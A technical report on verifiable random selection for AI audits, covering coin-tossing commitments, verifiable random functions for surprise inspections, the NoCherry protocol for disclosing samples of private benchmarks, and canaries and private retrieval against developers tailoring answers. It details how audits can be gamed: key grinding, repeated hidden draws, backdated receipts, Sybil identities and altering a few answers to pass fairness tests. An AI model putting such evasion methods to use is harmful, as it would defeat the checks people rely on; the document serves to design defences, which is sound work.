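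In Blum's 1981 coin-tossing protocol, the parties sign the important messages, and Bob's signed reply repeats the numbers Alice sent, which ties the reply to one particular toss. If either party stops halfway, the other can take the signed messages to a judge, who orders the party that stopped to finish. Blum gave the judge this power because Alice might dislike the result and claim that Bob's guess never arrived.

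Court orders take time, so the contract between evaluator and developer should also count refusal as a failed audit. The developer then can't gain by refusing, as long as failing is at least as bad for it as anything the sample could expose. An ordinary fail may not be bad enough, since a developer hiding evidence of a crime would rather fail than reveal it. The contract could also let the evaluator respond to a refusal by reading the whole pool or, if that is too large, any logs it chooses.

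An evaluator with that right has a motive to claim that the developer refused when it didn't. Both parties should therefore post their secrets by a fixed deadline to a public record that neither controls. Allowing an extra day for technical trouble does no harm if the pool is locked, because the commitments have already fixed the seed. Each party can also leave a sealed copy of its secret with a notary once both commitments are public, so that neither can use a lost secret as an excuse.

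The order of the reveals matters as much as the penalty, because only the last party to reveal can veto the draw. If the developer holds the logs, it should reveal first. The simplest way to arrange this is Blum's telephone call with the evaluator as Alice. The evaluator commits to e, the developer publishes d openly, and the evaluator then reveals e. This gives the veto to the evaluator, which hasn't read the logs and usually can't tell whether a sample is convenient. The evaluator might still want a particular log that a whistle-blower mentioned, so it should lose its fee if it fails to reveal, and the final report should disclose the abandoned draw. If the evaluator holds the pool, as with its own private test set, the roles should be reversed.

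For an ordinary commercial audit, this order and a strict penalty are better than a VDF, because they need no slow computation or new cryptographic assumptions. They are less useful if the penalty can't be enforced, for instance when a developer is close to bankruptcy or when one government inspects computing jobs in another's data centres. In those cases it makes sense to add the VDF and wait the extra hour.

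## Verifiable random functions and secret draws

A randomness beacon gives everyone the seed at the same moment, which suits a draw from a locked pool but not an unannounced audit. Suppose an evaluator uses the beacon value published at 6 a.m. to choose which AI companies to visit that day. Every company can immediately run the same calculation, so those selected can prepare before the inspectors arrive, and the rest know they won't be visited that day. Commit-reveal has the same drawback if a company contributes to the seed. The evaluator needs a draw that others can verify afterwards but can't compute in advance.

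A *verifiable random function* (VRF) is a function with a secret key. Its outputs look random to anyone who lacks the key. The key's owner can evaluate the function on any input and attach a short proof that the output is correct.

### What the definition requires

*Verifiable Random Functions* (Micali, Rabin and Vadhan, 1999) introduced VRFs to fix a weakness in ordinary keyed functions. An evaluator could hash each input together with a secret x, and the results would look random. But nobody else could recompute the hash, so the evaluator could announce any number it liked. Publishing x would let others check the results, but it would also let them compute all future ones.

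A VRF has four parts:

- *Key generation* produces a secret key and a matching public key.
- *Evaluation* computes the output from the secret key and an input. The same key and input always give the same output.
- *Proving* computes a proof from the secret key and the input.
- *Verification* takes the public key, input, output and proof, and accepts or rejects.

*Provability* means that correctly computed outputs pass verification. *Uniqueness* means that no input has valid proofs for two different outputs, even if a cheater chose the public key. Micali and colleagues define *pseudorandomness* through a game. An attacker gets the public key, requests outputs and proofs for any inputs it chooses, and then names a new input. It receives, with equal probability, either the true output for that input or a random string. It may ask about other inputs before guessing which it received. The VRF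 is pseudorandom if no attacker with feasible computing power guesses right noticeably more than half the time. A company that has seen the proofs for every past audit day therefore can't predict tomorrow's selection.

A hashed digital signature can serve as a VRF output only if each message has just one valid signature, as with drand's BLS signatures. In *SoK*, Choi, Manoj and Bonneau therefore class drand as a beacon based on a VRF with a shared key. But drand publishes each output immediately, whereas an evaluator planning surprise audits keeps its outputs secret for a while.

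### The elliptic-curve construction

In 2023 Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, in *RFC 9381*, specified a VRF for elliptic curves that needs no pairings. As in drand, the secret key is a number s and the public key is K = s·g, where g is a fixed point on the curve. The owner of the key does the following:

1. It hashes the input to a point P on the curve.
2. It multiplies P by the secret key to get Γ = s·P.
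3. It proves that Γ is the same multiple of P as K is of g, without revealing s.
4. It hashes Γ to get the output.

Step 3 is a *proof of equal discrete logarithms*. The owner computes a one-time number w from the secret key and the input, hashes K, P, Γ, w·g and w·P to get a 128-bit number c, and calculates z = w + c·s, modulo the number of points in the group. The proof consists of Γ, c and z. The verifier computes z·g − c·K and z·P − c·Γ, which should equal w·g and w·P, and checks that hashing them with K, P and Γ gives c again.

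For example, if s = 7, w = 20 and c = 5, then z = 55. The verifier computes 55·g − 5·K, which is 55·g − 35·g = 20·g, and the same calculation with P and Γ gives 20·P.

Suppose a cheat tries to pass off 8·P as Γ. The cheat can put different multiples, u·g and v·P, into the hash, but then z must equal both u + 7c and v + 8c, which is possible only if c = u − v. Since the hash determines c after the cheat has chosen u and v, each attempt has about a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success.

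The number w must stay secret, and the owner must never use it for two inputs. If the owner above reused w = 20 and the second hash gave c = 9, the second z would be 83. Subtracting the two equations gives 28 = 4s, which reveals that s = 7. Goldberg and colleagues warn that even a poorly randomised w may expose the key after several proofs.

A proof takes 80 bytes on one of the two curves in the specification. *A Tale of Practical Verifiable Random Functions based on Post-Quantum Assumptions* (Esgin, 2023) reports that producing or checking one takes 0.1 milliseconds.

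### A year of unannounced audits

Suppose an evaluator wants to make surprise visits to 20 companies over 250 working days. Before the year begins, it publishes its public key and a statement S that numbers the companies and names a beacon round for 6 a.m. on each day. On day t, once the beacon value Rₜ is out, the evaluator visits company i if

VRF(s, Rₜ ‖ i) < T,

where S sets the threshold T at one hundredth of the range of possible outputs. Each company then has a 1 per cent chance of a visit each day. It can expect 2.5 visits a year, and has an 8 per cent chance of none. The Algorand blockchain uses almost the same formula to decide which participants take part in each round, as Choi and colleagues describe.

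When the inspectors arrive, they show the company its output and proof. The company can immediately confirm that the draw selected it, but learns nothing about the draws for other companies or later days. It can also turn away inspectors who have no valid proof, so the evaluator can't choose a company it dislikes and claim the visit is random.

After the year ends, the evaluator publishes the outputs and proofs for all 5,000 combinations of company and day, including the roughly 4,950 that the draw did not select. Otherwise, it could skip a visit to a favoured company and nobody would know that the output had fallen below T. Outsiders can then check that every output below T led to a visit, and should count any missing proof as a skipped visit.

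Participants in a blockchain lottery can likewise keep quiet about winning. Choi and colleagues suggest making everyone post losing outputs too, but acknowledge that the extra traffic cancels much of the benefit of a private lottery. The extra traffic isn't a problem for an audit programme, because all 5,000 proofs fit into 400 kilobytes and a computer can check them in about half a second.

The evaluator could instead publish each day's proofs that evening. Publishing them before the visits would reveal which companies had been selected, even with the names removed. A VRF proof doesn't conceal its input, so anyone with the public key could test a nameless proof against all 20 company numbers and find the one that fits.

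### What the key's owner can still do

A VRF hides the selection from the companies but not from the evaluator. If the input were only the date and the company's number, the evaluator could compute the whole year's visits on 1 January, and an employee could sell the list. Adding the beacon value Rₜ to the input reduces the evaluator's advance knowledge to a few hours. An evaluator that needs a week to arrange travel would have to use a beacon value from a week earlier, which gives its staff a week in which to leak the result. The proofs can't expose a leak, because they are the same whether or not someone warned the company.

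The evaluator could also give a company the secret key, which would let the company compute the selection every morning without further contact. Goldberg and colleagues point out that no VRF can guarantee pseudorandomness if its owner generated the key dishonestly, since the owner may have used a key that others know.

*Key grinding* means generating many keys and registering the one that gives the best results. With predictable inputs, an evaluator that wanted to avoid selecting three favoured companies all year would need to try about 1,900 keys on average. At 0.1 milliseconds per output, this would take less than three minutes. Fresh beacon values prevent key grinding if the evaluator registers its key before they appear. If the evaluator could register a key at 7 a.m., after seeing Rₜ, it would need only about 100 attempts to find one that selected a particular company that day.

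Replacing a key gives the evaluator another chance to grind. If the evaluator reports that someone has stolen its key, the replacement should apply only to beacon values published after the new key is registered, and the evaluator should still have to publish the old key's proofs. S must also name a single key, or the evaluator could register ten and use whichever gave the result it preferred. As in any draw, S must also fix the numbering of the companies, the threshold and the input format.

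A malformed key can do more damage than a well-chosen one. RFC 9381 also specifies a VRF based on RSA, in which the public key is a pair of numbers, e and n, and the proof is a number π such that πᵉ leaves a required remainder when divided by n. A properly generated key allows only one such π. But with e = 3 and n = 77, the numbers 1, 23 and 67 all leave a remainder of 1 when cubed. An evaluator with a full-sized key that has the same flaw could have several valid outputs for the same company and day, and publish one above T. Goldberg and colleagues therefore forbid the RSA version where the key's owner might cheat this way.

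The elliptic-curve version keeps its uniqueness even with a malicious key, as long as verifiers take the curve and the point g from the specification rather than from the evaluator. Verifiers must also turn on the optional public-key check. Without it, an evaluator could set s = 0, which would make Γ the curve's zero point for every input and every output the same. If that output were above T, no company would be visited all year, yet all 5,000 proofs would pass. The check rejects this key and a few other degenerate ones. With the check on, an unpredictable input gives a random-looking output however the evaluator generated its key, so early registration and a fresh beacon value are enough to prevent bias.

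### Splitting the key

Early registration doesn't stop leaks or force the evaluator to publish its proofs, but splitting the key among several trustees helps with both. *Efficient Construction of (Distributed) Verifiable Random Functions* (Dodis, 2002) gave an early method for this, and *Distributed Randomness in Adversarial Settings* (Choi, 2025) describes a version that works on ordinary elliptic curves.

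Suppose five trustees generate a key s together, as drand's nodes do, so that any three can use it but none ever sees it. Each morning, after the beacon value appears, each trustee multiplies each company's point P by its share of the key. It sends the results privately to the evaluator, each with a proof of equal discrete logarithms that exposes a wrong result. The evaluator combines three correct results for a company to get that company's Γ.

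No single trustee learns which companies the draw selected, and a thief who copies one trustee's share learns nothing useful. If the evaluator refuses to publish its proofs at the end of the year, any three trustees can publish them. The trustees can refuse to process any input that does not follow S.

Three trustees could still collude to compute each day's selection as soon as the beacon value appeared. The draw also fails on any morning when fewer than three are available. The evaluator's staff must know where they are going, so the destination could still leak in the final hours before a visit.

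### When hashes are enough

An evaluator doesn't need a VRF if it can wait until the end of the year to prove its results. It can choose a secret x, publish a salted commitment to it before the year begins, and visit company i on day t if H(x ‖ Rₜ ‖ i) falls below the threshold. At the end of the year it reveals x, and anyone can recompute all 5,000 results. One advantage over a VRF is that the evaluator cannot hold back an awkward result, because revealing x discloses them all.

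The disadvantage is that a company visited in March cannot verify until December that the draw selected it. If the evaluator revealed x in March, every company could compute whether it had been selected each morning for the rest of the year.

Using a different secret for each day doesn't fully solve this. If inspectors showed the day's secret to the first company they visited, that company could work out who was next and warn them. The evaluator can avoid this by generating a separate secret for each company and day, 5,000 in all, and committing to them with a *hash tree*. It hashes each secret, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one 32-byte value remains, and publishes that value. To prove one selection, it reveals one secret and the 13 neighbouring hashes that connect it to the published value. This proof is 448 bytes long and discloses nothing about the other secrets.

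For a fixed list of 20 companies, the hash tree is the better choice because it gives each company immediate proof and depends only on a hash function. Both curves in RFC 9381 are about 256 bits, and the disclosures of December 2026 have raised doubts about curves of that size. If somebody could compute s from the public key, they could predict each day's visits once Rₜ appeared. They still couldn't prove a false output, because the argument against cheating doesn't depend on keeping s secret.

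A VRF is worth its complexity when the evaluator must prove individual selections promptly but cannot list the inputs in advance. For instance, an evaluator might want to inspect one in 10,000 conversations as they arrive, using a hash of each conversation as the input. A VRF accepts any input, while a hash tree has no place for a conversation that nobody has seen yet. A VRF also makes it easier to involve trustees, who can share one key instead of thousands of secrets.

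### Post-quantum VRFs

A large quantum computer could recover the secret key from the public key in either type of VRF in RFC 9381. Cryptographers have proposed several replacements, and Esgin compared five of them with the elliptic-curve VRF in 2023.

| VRF | Based on | Public key (bytes) | Proof (bytes) | Outputs per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve VRF (not post-quantum) | elliptic curves | 32 | 80 | unlimited |
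| SL-VRF | block cipher | 48 | 40,000 | unlimited |
| LaV | lattices | 6,400 | 12,000 | unlimited |
| LB-VRF | lattices | 3,300 | 5,000 | 1 |
| X-VRF | hash functions | 64 | 2,720 | 262,144 |
| iVRF | hash functions | 32 | 608 | 262,144 |

Ensuring that each input has only one valid output is a recurring difficulty. X-VRF hashes a signature from XMSS, a scheme whose key contains many one-time keys. If the signer could choose which one-time key to use, each input would have up to 262,144 valid outputs, so X-VRF must assign a one-time key to each draw in advance.

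The last scheme in the table, iVRF, is an *indexed* VRF, in which each draw has a number and its own secret. It gives up some secrecy, since revealing the secret for one number lets anyone compute the output for every input under that number. Esgin and Ersoy report that computing or checking an output takes at most 0.02 milliseconds, faster than the elliptic-curve VRF that Algorand uses. The hash tree for 20 companies works in much the same way, with one number for each company and day. At 5,000 numbers a year, an iVRF key would last 52 years.

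More compact schemes without that restriction have appeared since. *Verifiable random function from the Deuring correspondence and higher dimensional isogenies* (Leroux, 2025) presents DeuringVRF, which uses isogenies, or maps between elliptic curves. Its public key and proof together take about 450 bytes, and its uniqueness does not depend on any unproven assumption about what attackers can compute. *Key Updatable Hash Based VRF* (Ghosh, Dutta and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) builds a VRF from hash functions and pseudorandom generators and lets the key's owner update it. Ethereum will need to replace its current source of randomness when it retires its BLS keys, and the forum post *RANDAO Breaks at L\** proposes a hash-based VRF for this.

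Blockchains need small proofs because thousands of computers store and forward them, but an audit programme can handle large ones. With SL-VRF, which has the largest proofs in the table, a year's 5,000 proofs would occupy 200 megabytes, and computing the 20 outputs for one morning would take about 15 seconds. The greater obstacle for evaluators is that most of these schemes are new and few people have tried to break them. An evaluator that needs post-quantum security now should use a hash tree if it can number its draws in advance.

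## Proving that a disclosed sample of a private test set was not cherry-picked

Publishing a benchmark's questions risks their ending up in models' training data, but outsiders can't check the quality of questions that are kept secret. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model the company tested could recall the reference solution or the exact wording of some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 programming tasks.

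FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI, is almost entirely private. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the set. Epoch found and disclosed these errors itself. Outsiders could hardly have found them, because only twelve problems are public. If outsiders had been able to examine twelve problems drawn at random from the old set, there would have been a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one contained an error.

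If the holder picks the twelve items itself, readers can learn little from them about the rest of the test set. Readers may also have reasons to doubt a holder's claim that it did not cherry-pick the sample. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI, whose models the benchmark tests, commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has access to all but 50 of those.

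The holder of a private test set has to commit to every question before a randomness beacon selects the sample. Otherwise, because each question is just a file, the holder could rewrite one after learning that it had been selected. NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Use Cases* points out that a public random draw is enough by itself when nobody can swap the selected object, such as a blood sample from athlete number 47.

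### From the auditor's choice to a public draw

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform for testing models on private questions and a way to check the questions' quality. The owner of the questions sends the auditor a separate commitment to each one, the auditor picks some of the commitments at random, and the owner opens those. If fewer than 95 per cent of the questions are good, the chance that 100 random ones all pass is at most about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent.

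The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises a bad question, which can be difficult. Three experts independently reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. OpenAI later had at least six engineers re-examine each of 138 tasks that one of its models did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 82.

TRUCE's procedure also convinces only the auditor. Karamuk and colleagues note that the auditor supplies the randomness, so third parties cannot recheck the selection. An auditor who wanted to please the owner could ask for the questions the owner suggested.

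Rajore and colleagues identified another weakness: an owner could show the auditor a good set of questions but test models on a poor one. To prevent this, they propose that the owner give auditors and developers the same commitment to the questions, then prove in zero knowledge that the evaluation used those questions. Alternatively, secure hardware could check the questions against the commitment before running the test.

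*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a platform called PeerBench, in which participants called validators write private tests and publish commitments to them. They also run the models and publish commitments to the answers. A value from drand, the distributed randomness beacon, then determines which questions and answers each validator must disclose, replacing the auditor's choice. Other validators compare these with the commitments and put the same questions to the models again, which tests the reported scores as well as the questions. A large mismatch leads to an investigation.

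After about a month, PeerBench validators publish everything and retire the tests. Outsiders can then see all the questions, so a sample could not mislead them for long, but the validators have to write a new set for every round. Wohnig and colleagues would like to allow some reuse, because good tests are hard to write. With reuse, some questions would stay secret, and outsiders would have to judge them from the sample. The proposal also relies on a single coordinating server, which could help a validator by accepting a late commitment. Nor does the proposal explain how to stop a validator from committing several times and using the best result.

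NoCherry, the protocol that Karamuk and colleagues published in November 2026, addresses both gaps. Two of its three authors also worked on PeerBench.

### NoCherry step by step

Suppose a holder has 1,000 private questions and has agreed to disclose 10 per cent of them.

1. The holder hashes each question to get hᵢ, generates a random 32-byte salt sᵢ, and computes cᵢ = SHA-256(tag ‖ sᵢ ‖ hᵢ), where the tag is a fixed label.
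2. It lists the 1,000 values of cᵢ and adds the percentage to disclose, the selection method, the number of the current drand round and a name for the audit. It then signs the whole list, which is now the commitment.
3. It sends the commitment to several servers run by independent organisations. Each server checks the signature and records when the commitment arrived.
4. Three to six seconds after the signing, drand publishes the value that decides the draw. Each server combines this value with the hash of the commitment to get a seed, and uses a Fisher–Yates shuffle to select 100 questions.
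5. Each server returns a signed receipt that contains the commitment, its arrival time, the drand value and the list of selected questions.
6. The holder publishes the selected questions and their salts. It may disclose others as well, but it must label them as voluntary, so that it cannot pass off a favourite question as a random one.

An outside verifier needs only the receipts and the published questions. It checks the signatures and the drand value, confirms that the recorded arrival time precedes the drand round, and repeats the draw. It then hashes each question with its salt and compares the result with the commitment. These checks don't require contacting a server, so the evidence remains usable if the servers shut down. For 100,000 items, checking a receipt takes about 0.1 seconds on a laptop, and checking 10,000 disclosed items takes another 0.3 seconds.

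The servers never see the undisclosed questions, and the salts stop anyone from testing guesses about them. An earlier draft, NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Service Specification*, used unsalted hashes, so a developer with an exact copy of a question in its training data could have hashed it and learned whether the question was in the test set.

### Why all servers must use the same round

In the earlier draft, each server used the first drand value due after the commitment arrived. drand's quicknet network publishes a value every three seconds, so a small delay could change the sample. NoCherry's *Deterministic Beacon Round Across Multiple Servers* records that on 7 February 2026, two servers registered a commitment at about 16:02:32 and a third did so two seconds later. A new drand round had begun in between, so the third server used a different value. A holder with receipts for two different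 samples could publish whichever it preferred.

NoCherry now prevents this with an *anchor round*. The holder includes the number of the current round, *a*, in the signed commitment, and every server must use round *a* + 2. If round *a* is due at 12:00:00, round *a* + 2 is due at 12:00:06. A server must refuse any commitment that arrives at 12:00:05 or later, which leaves a one-second margin for small errors in the server's clock. A server that receives the commitment too late may not use a later round, because the servers would disagree again.

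The project's first anchor proposal was unsafe because it used round *a* + 1 but accepted anchors up to nine seconds old. A holder could have waited for the value of round *a* + 1, spent the next six seconds trying different commitments until one gave a good sample, and then submitted that one with *a* as its anchor. NoCherry's design note lists this attack as blocked, but its proposed limits would have allowed it.

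Karamuk and colleagues tested the final rule with three servers on a local testbed and live drand values. Without an anchor, the servers used different rounds in 7 of 60 trials when the commitment reached the last server half a second after the first. This rose to 30 of 60 trials with a gap of 1.5 seconds and to all 60 with a gap of three seconds. These results match the three-second schedule, under which a gap of σ seconds should lead the servers to use different rounds in σ/3 of trials. The samples also differed in 208 of the 211 trials where the servers used different rounds.

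With an anchor, the servers accepted 807 of 1,890 submissions, and all 807 used the correct round. The servers refused many submissions because the researchers deliberately delayed most of them by one to six seconds. Of those sent immediately, the servers accepted only 70 per cent when the holder relied on a public relay's "latest" value to determine the current round, because the relay was often several seconds behind. They accepted 97 per cent when the holder also checked its own clock and used whichever round was later.

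Even with the better method, all three servers accepted the commitment in only 126 of 140 trials. Acceptance could be lower in practice, because the trials ran on a local testbed with no internet delays between distant servers and no clock drift. Karamuk and colleagues mention that a later round would give submissions more time to arrive, and a full day's gap would eliminate nearly all of the refusals.

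### Hidden attempts

The anchor does not stop a holder from registering many commitments to the same questions. Changing one salt, reordering the list or adding a dummy question gives the commitment a different hash, and therefore an unrelated sample. The holder can submit all the commitments at once with the same anchor, wait for the drand value, and publish only the receipts for the best sample.

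To see how much this helps, let P be the chance that one sample contains at least one bad question. If the holder makes *g* attempts, the samples are effectively independent, so the chance that all of them contain a bad question is Pᵍ. The holder escapes detection if at least one sample is clean, which has probability

1 − Pᵍ.

If ten of 1,000 questions are bad, a random sample of 100 has a 0.653 probability of including at least one of them. A holder who draws one sample therefore has a 35 per cent chance of disclosing no bad questions. Drawing five samples and choosing which to disclose raises that chance to 1 − 0.653⁵, or 88 per cent.

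| Hidden attempts | Chance of escape with 10 bad questions | With 50 bad questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.45% |
| 2 | 57% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 88% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 4.4% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 36% |

Grinding is harder when the test set has more bad questions, but each attempt takes little effort. In its introduction, the NoCherry project invites people who commit a single file to commit it again if the draw does not select it. The purpose is harmless, since repeated draws make it likely that the file will eventually be audited. But a cheat can also keep drawing until a sample looks good.

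Hidden attempts also undermine deterrence. With one bad question and a 10 per cent sample, five hidden attempts cut the holder's chance of being caught from 10 per cent to 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The loss needed to deter cheating then rises from nine times the gain to 99,999 times.

### One commitment per name

NoCherry guards against cherry-picking by allowing only one commitment under each name. A name consists of the holder's public key, a label such as "maths benchmark", and a sequence number. Before the draw, the evaluator announces the name it will accept and the servers whose receipts it will require. Once a server has registered a commitment under a name, it must refuse any other under that name.

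One honest server is enough to limit the holder to one commitment per name. Suppose the evaluator requires receipts from three servers, two of which are helping the holder. Those two could register a hundred commitments under the same name, but the third will sign a receipt for only one, so the other 99 can never have a full set of receipts.

The holder might still try to abandon a draw if it dislikes the sample. Since drand's values are public, the holder can compute its sample before anyone else sees a receipt, then claim that one of the servers failed to respond and ask to start again under a new name. The excuse would be plausible because, in the local tests, 10 per cent of trials failed to complete at one or more of the three servers even with the better clock method.

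After the draw, the evaluator must therefore ask each server directly for a signed list of the commitments it holds under the holder's key. If any required server has a commitment with the announced name and the holder's valid signature, that commitment counts as the audit, and the holder must produce a complete set of receipts and disclosures for it or fail. The evaluator may allow a new name only if every server replies and none has a commitment under the old name. A dishonest server cannot frame the holder by inventing an entry, because it cannot forge the holder's signature.

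This means an honest holder fails the audit if one server breaks down at the wrong moment. Requiring more servers makes it more likely that at least one is honest, but also that at least one will be unavailable. A longer wait before the draw helps, because the holder can keep resubmitting the same commitment until every server has registered it. The evaluator must also request the commitment before the servers delete it, which the earlier specification allowed after a month. Without the commitment, the evaluator cannot check the holder's signature.

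### Free identities

The name rule protects an evaluator only if it fixes the name in advance. If a website displays any benchmark with valid receipts, a maintainer can create 100 signing keys, register the same questions under each, and submit the key that yields the best sample. No server has broken a rule in this case, because each key has exactly one commitment.

Posing as many parties in this way is called a Sybil attack. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites Douceur's result that, under realistic assumptions, nobody can prevent such attacks without a central authority that vouches for identities. The paper also cites work by Friedman and Resnick on the harm caused by easily replaced pseudonyms. A community that lets people change pseudonyms freely has to distrust every newcomer, including honest ones.

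NoCherry lets a server confirm that a key belongs to an online identifier, but a holder can create new identifiers as easily as new keys. Karamuk and colleagues therefore leave identity checks to whoever runs the benchmark. They plan to use NoCherry in a video benchmark that admits institutions by invitation and gives each one a single identity. PeerBench would instead require validators to provide credentials, such as an institutional email address, and a deposit that they lose if they misbehave. An email address is weak protection because a university issues thousands of them. The deposit works better because a holder with 100 identities would have to pay 100 deposits.

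Auditing one known benchmark is much simpler. The evaluator can get the holder's key from the holder's official website, announce it with the name, and then ignore all other keys.

### Backdated receipts

The protocol's only evidence of when a commitment arrived is the servers' signed statements. A dishonest server could wait for the drand value, let the holder try different salts until the sample contained no bad questions, and then sign a receipt with an earlier time. Even with 50 bad questions among 1,000, the holder would need only about 220 tries on average, which a computer could do quickly.

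Under NoCherry's earlier specification, a dishonest server could backdate a commitment by more than one drand period (about three seconds), because drand's schedule is public and anyone can write an old round number on a new commitment. The specification incorrectly gave one period as the limit. It also treated a commitment as registered if a single server accepted it, so a holder could have run that server itself. The November paper drops the limit and assumes instead that at least one required server reports the time honestly. The receipts give no assurance to an outside verifier who doubts all of the servers.

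Karamuk and colleagues suggest two improvements. The first is for the holder to sign the drand value of the anchor round as well as its number, which would prove that the commitment was not signed before that value existed. This would not prevent backdating, because a cheat who acts after the draw also knows the anchor's value. The second is a timestamp from an external service, which can prevent backdating by showing that the commitment existed before the draw. Some of these services record their timestamps on the Bitcoin blockchain, which adds a block about every ten minutes. That is too slow to confirm that something happened within a six-second window, but it would be enough if the commitment were made a day before the draw. The holder could also post the commitment's hash in several public places, so that outsiders would no longer depend on the servers' clocks.

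The longer wait has become more valuable since the cryptographic disclosures of December 2026. NoCherry signs its commitments and receipts with Ed25519, whose elliptic curve of about 256 bits may no longer be secure. Anyone who could forge these signatures could create backdated receipts from every required server, but public copies of the commitment's hash, made a day before the draw, would expose the forgery. The security of drand's quicknet, the only beacon NoCherry's current software accepts, is also in doubt for similar reasons, although the design allows another beacon to replace it.

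### Questions outside the sample's reach

A random sample represents only the committed list. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, of which 50 are faulty. Its maintainer could leave the faulty questions off the list but still use them for scoring. Alternatively, the maintainer could list all 500 along with 4,500 sound questions that no model ever has to answer. A 10 per cent sample would then contain about five faulty questions out of 500, suggesting an error rate of 1 per cent instead of 10.

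Checking that the list has the advertised number of questions would catch crude versions of this trick. A stronger remedy is to tie the scores to the commitment, either through TRUCE's proofs or by having the holder commit to the models' answers, as in PeerBench. The evaluator can then require the published score to be the average over every question on the list, and check that score using the disclosed questions and answers.

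The holder may also refuse to open a selected question. NoCherry's introduction describes disclosure as optional, so a holder could quietly withhold ten faulty questions from a sample of 100 and publish the other 90. The verification software reports missing questions, and the evaluator should count each as a failure, as it would a missing log. If some questions are too sensitive to publish, such as those with dangerous information about pathogens, the holder should list them separately before the draw and agree on a reviewer who may see them in private.

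### The cost of disclosure

Every audit uses up part of the private set, because developers can train on the disclosed questions. If each audit draws a random 10 per cent of the original list, including questions already disclosed, about 41 per cent of the questions will be public after five audits and 65 per cent after ten.

Disclosing questions does less damage to a large test set than to a small one. The SAT, a US university admissions test, has about 20,000 active questions according to NoCherry's list of use cases, so disclosing 5 per cent would give reviewers 1,000 to examine. FrontierMath has 338 problems. If 17 of them, or 5 per cent, were still faulty, an evaluator would have to disclose 54 randomly drawn problems to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty one. Each of those 54 may have taken a mathematician days to write and check. The evaluator could reduce the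 damage by showing the selected problems only to reviewers who promise confidentiality. The public could still verify the draw, but would have to trust those reviewers' judgement of the problems.

Some tests need no private set. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) considers questions that a public program generates from a random seed. A lottery result can supply the seed once the model is final, so the developer cannot have trained on those particular questions. The developer does most of the testing, and the auditor rechecks a small part. If the auditor must distinguish acceptable errors in the claimed score from unacceptable ones that are five percentage points larger, the developer evaluates on the order of 1/0.05², or 400, questions and the auditor only about 1/0.05, or 20, both multiplied by constants that depend on the required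 confidence. However, Couteau and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators rarely care about performance on synthetic questions for its own sake.

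## Preventing developers from adjusting their answers to the selected questions

A commitment can fix the questions in a test set before the draw, but not the answers of a model that nobody has questioned yet. If the developer sees the selected questions, it can give the evaluator better answers than its users would get, even if the draw was fair. Meta's clean-up of the ads that Japanese regulators were likely to search for worked in much the same way. Advance notice makes this easier, and Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulators currently have to tell companies that an audit is coming. They also mention a study of polarisation on Facebook that drew criticism because the recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study.

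The developer may need to alter very few answers to pass. Godinot and colleagues show this for *demographic parity*, a fairness test that compares how often a model gives a favourable answer to two groups of people. Suppose an evaluator submits 400 loan applications, 200 from men and 200 from women, and allows a gap of up to five percentage points. The model approves 120 men (60 per cent) and 108 women (54 per cent), so it fails with a gap of six points. Each altered answer changes one group's approval rate by half a point, so approving two more women would reduce the gap to five points and the model would pass.

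In general, let d be the true gap, ε the largest gap allowed and n_min the number of questions about the smaller group. One altered answer closes the gap by at most 1/n_min, so the developer must alter at least (d − ε) × n_min answers, rounded up. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, one altered answer would move their approval rate by 2.5 points, more than enough to pass. Ordinary test scores are almost as easy to manipulate, since altering four answers out of 400 can raise a score by one point.

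### Canaries

An evaluator can try to catch altered answers with *canaries*, which are queries whose correct answers it already knows. Suppose it mixes k canaries into an audit of n questions, and the developer alters m answers. If a canary looks like any other question, the developer alters its answer with probability m/n. The developer may recognise some canaries, however, and answer those honestly. If q is the probability that a canary goes unrecognised, each one exposes the developer with probability qm/n and fails to do so with probability 1 − qm/n. Treating the canaries as independent, the chance that at least one exposes the developer is

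P = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

If a developer alters two of 400 answers and q = 0.8, the chance of catching the developer is 2 per cent with five canaries and 18 per cent with 50. A 95 per cent chance would require 748 canaries, which is more than the number of questions in the audit.

The formula also assumes that an honest developer never gets a canary wrong. Whether this is true depends on where the known answers come from. Godinot and colleagues suggest asking crowdworkers or querying the developer's public interface. Crowdworkers can supply the right answer, but not the answer that the model gives its users. One of the models in the paper's experiments is right about 82 per cent of the time, so an honest developer using it would match all five of five such canaries only 37 per cent of the time. The public interface is a better source, but the developer can search its logs for audit questions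 that someone recently asked, which lowers q. A language model may also give different answers to the same question, so the evaluator should use only canaries that the model answers consistently.

### Hiding the questions in a larger pool

With so few canaries available, Godinot and colleagues try to make the developer alter more answers, by hiding which ones count. Their protocol, R²esPIR, has four steps:

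1. The evaluator and the developer agree on a large pool of questions. Either can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions until the pool is representative.
2. The developer runs its model on the whole pool and commits to the resulting table of answers.
3. The evaluator draws a random sample from the pool and fetches the answers to those questions without revealing which ones it wants.
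4. The evaluator calculates the gap in the sample and decides whether the developer passes.

Step 3 uses *private information retrieval* (PIR), which lets the evaluator fetch an item from a database without the database's owner learning which item it was. Downloading the whole table would also hide the evaluator's choice, but it would disclose every answer, and the developer may consider the answers business secrets.

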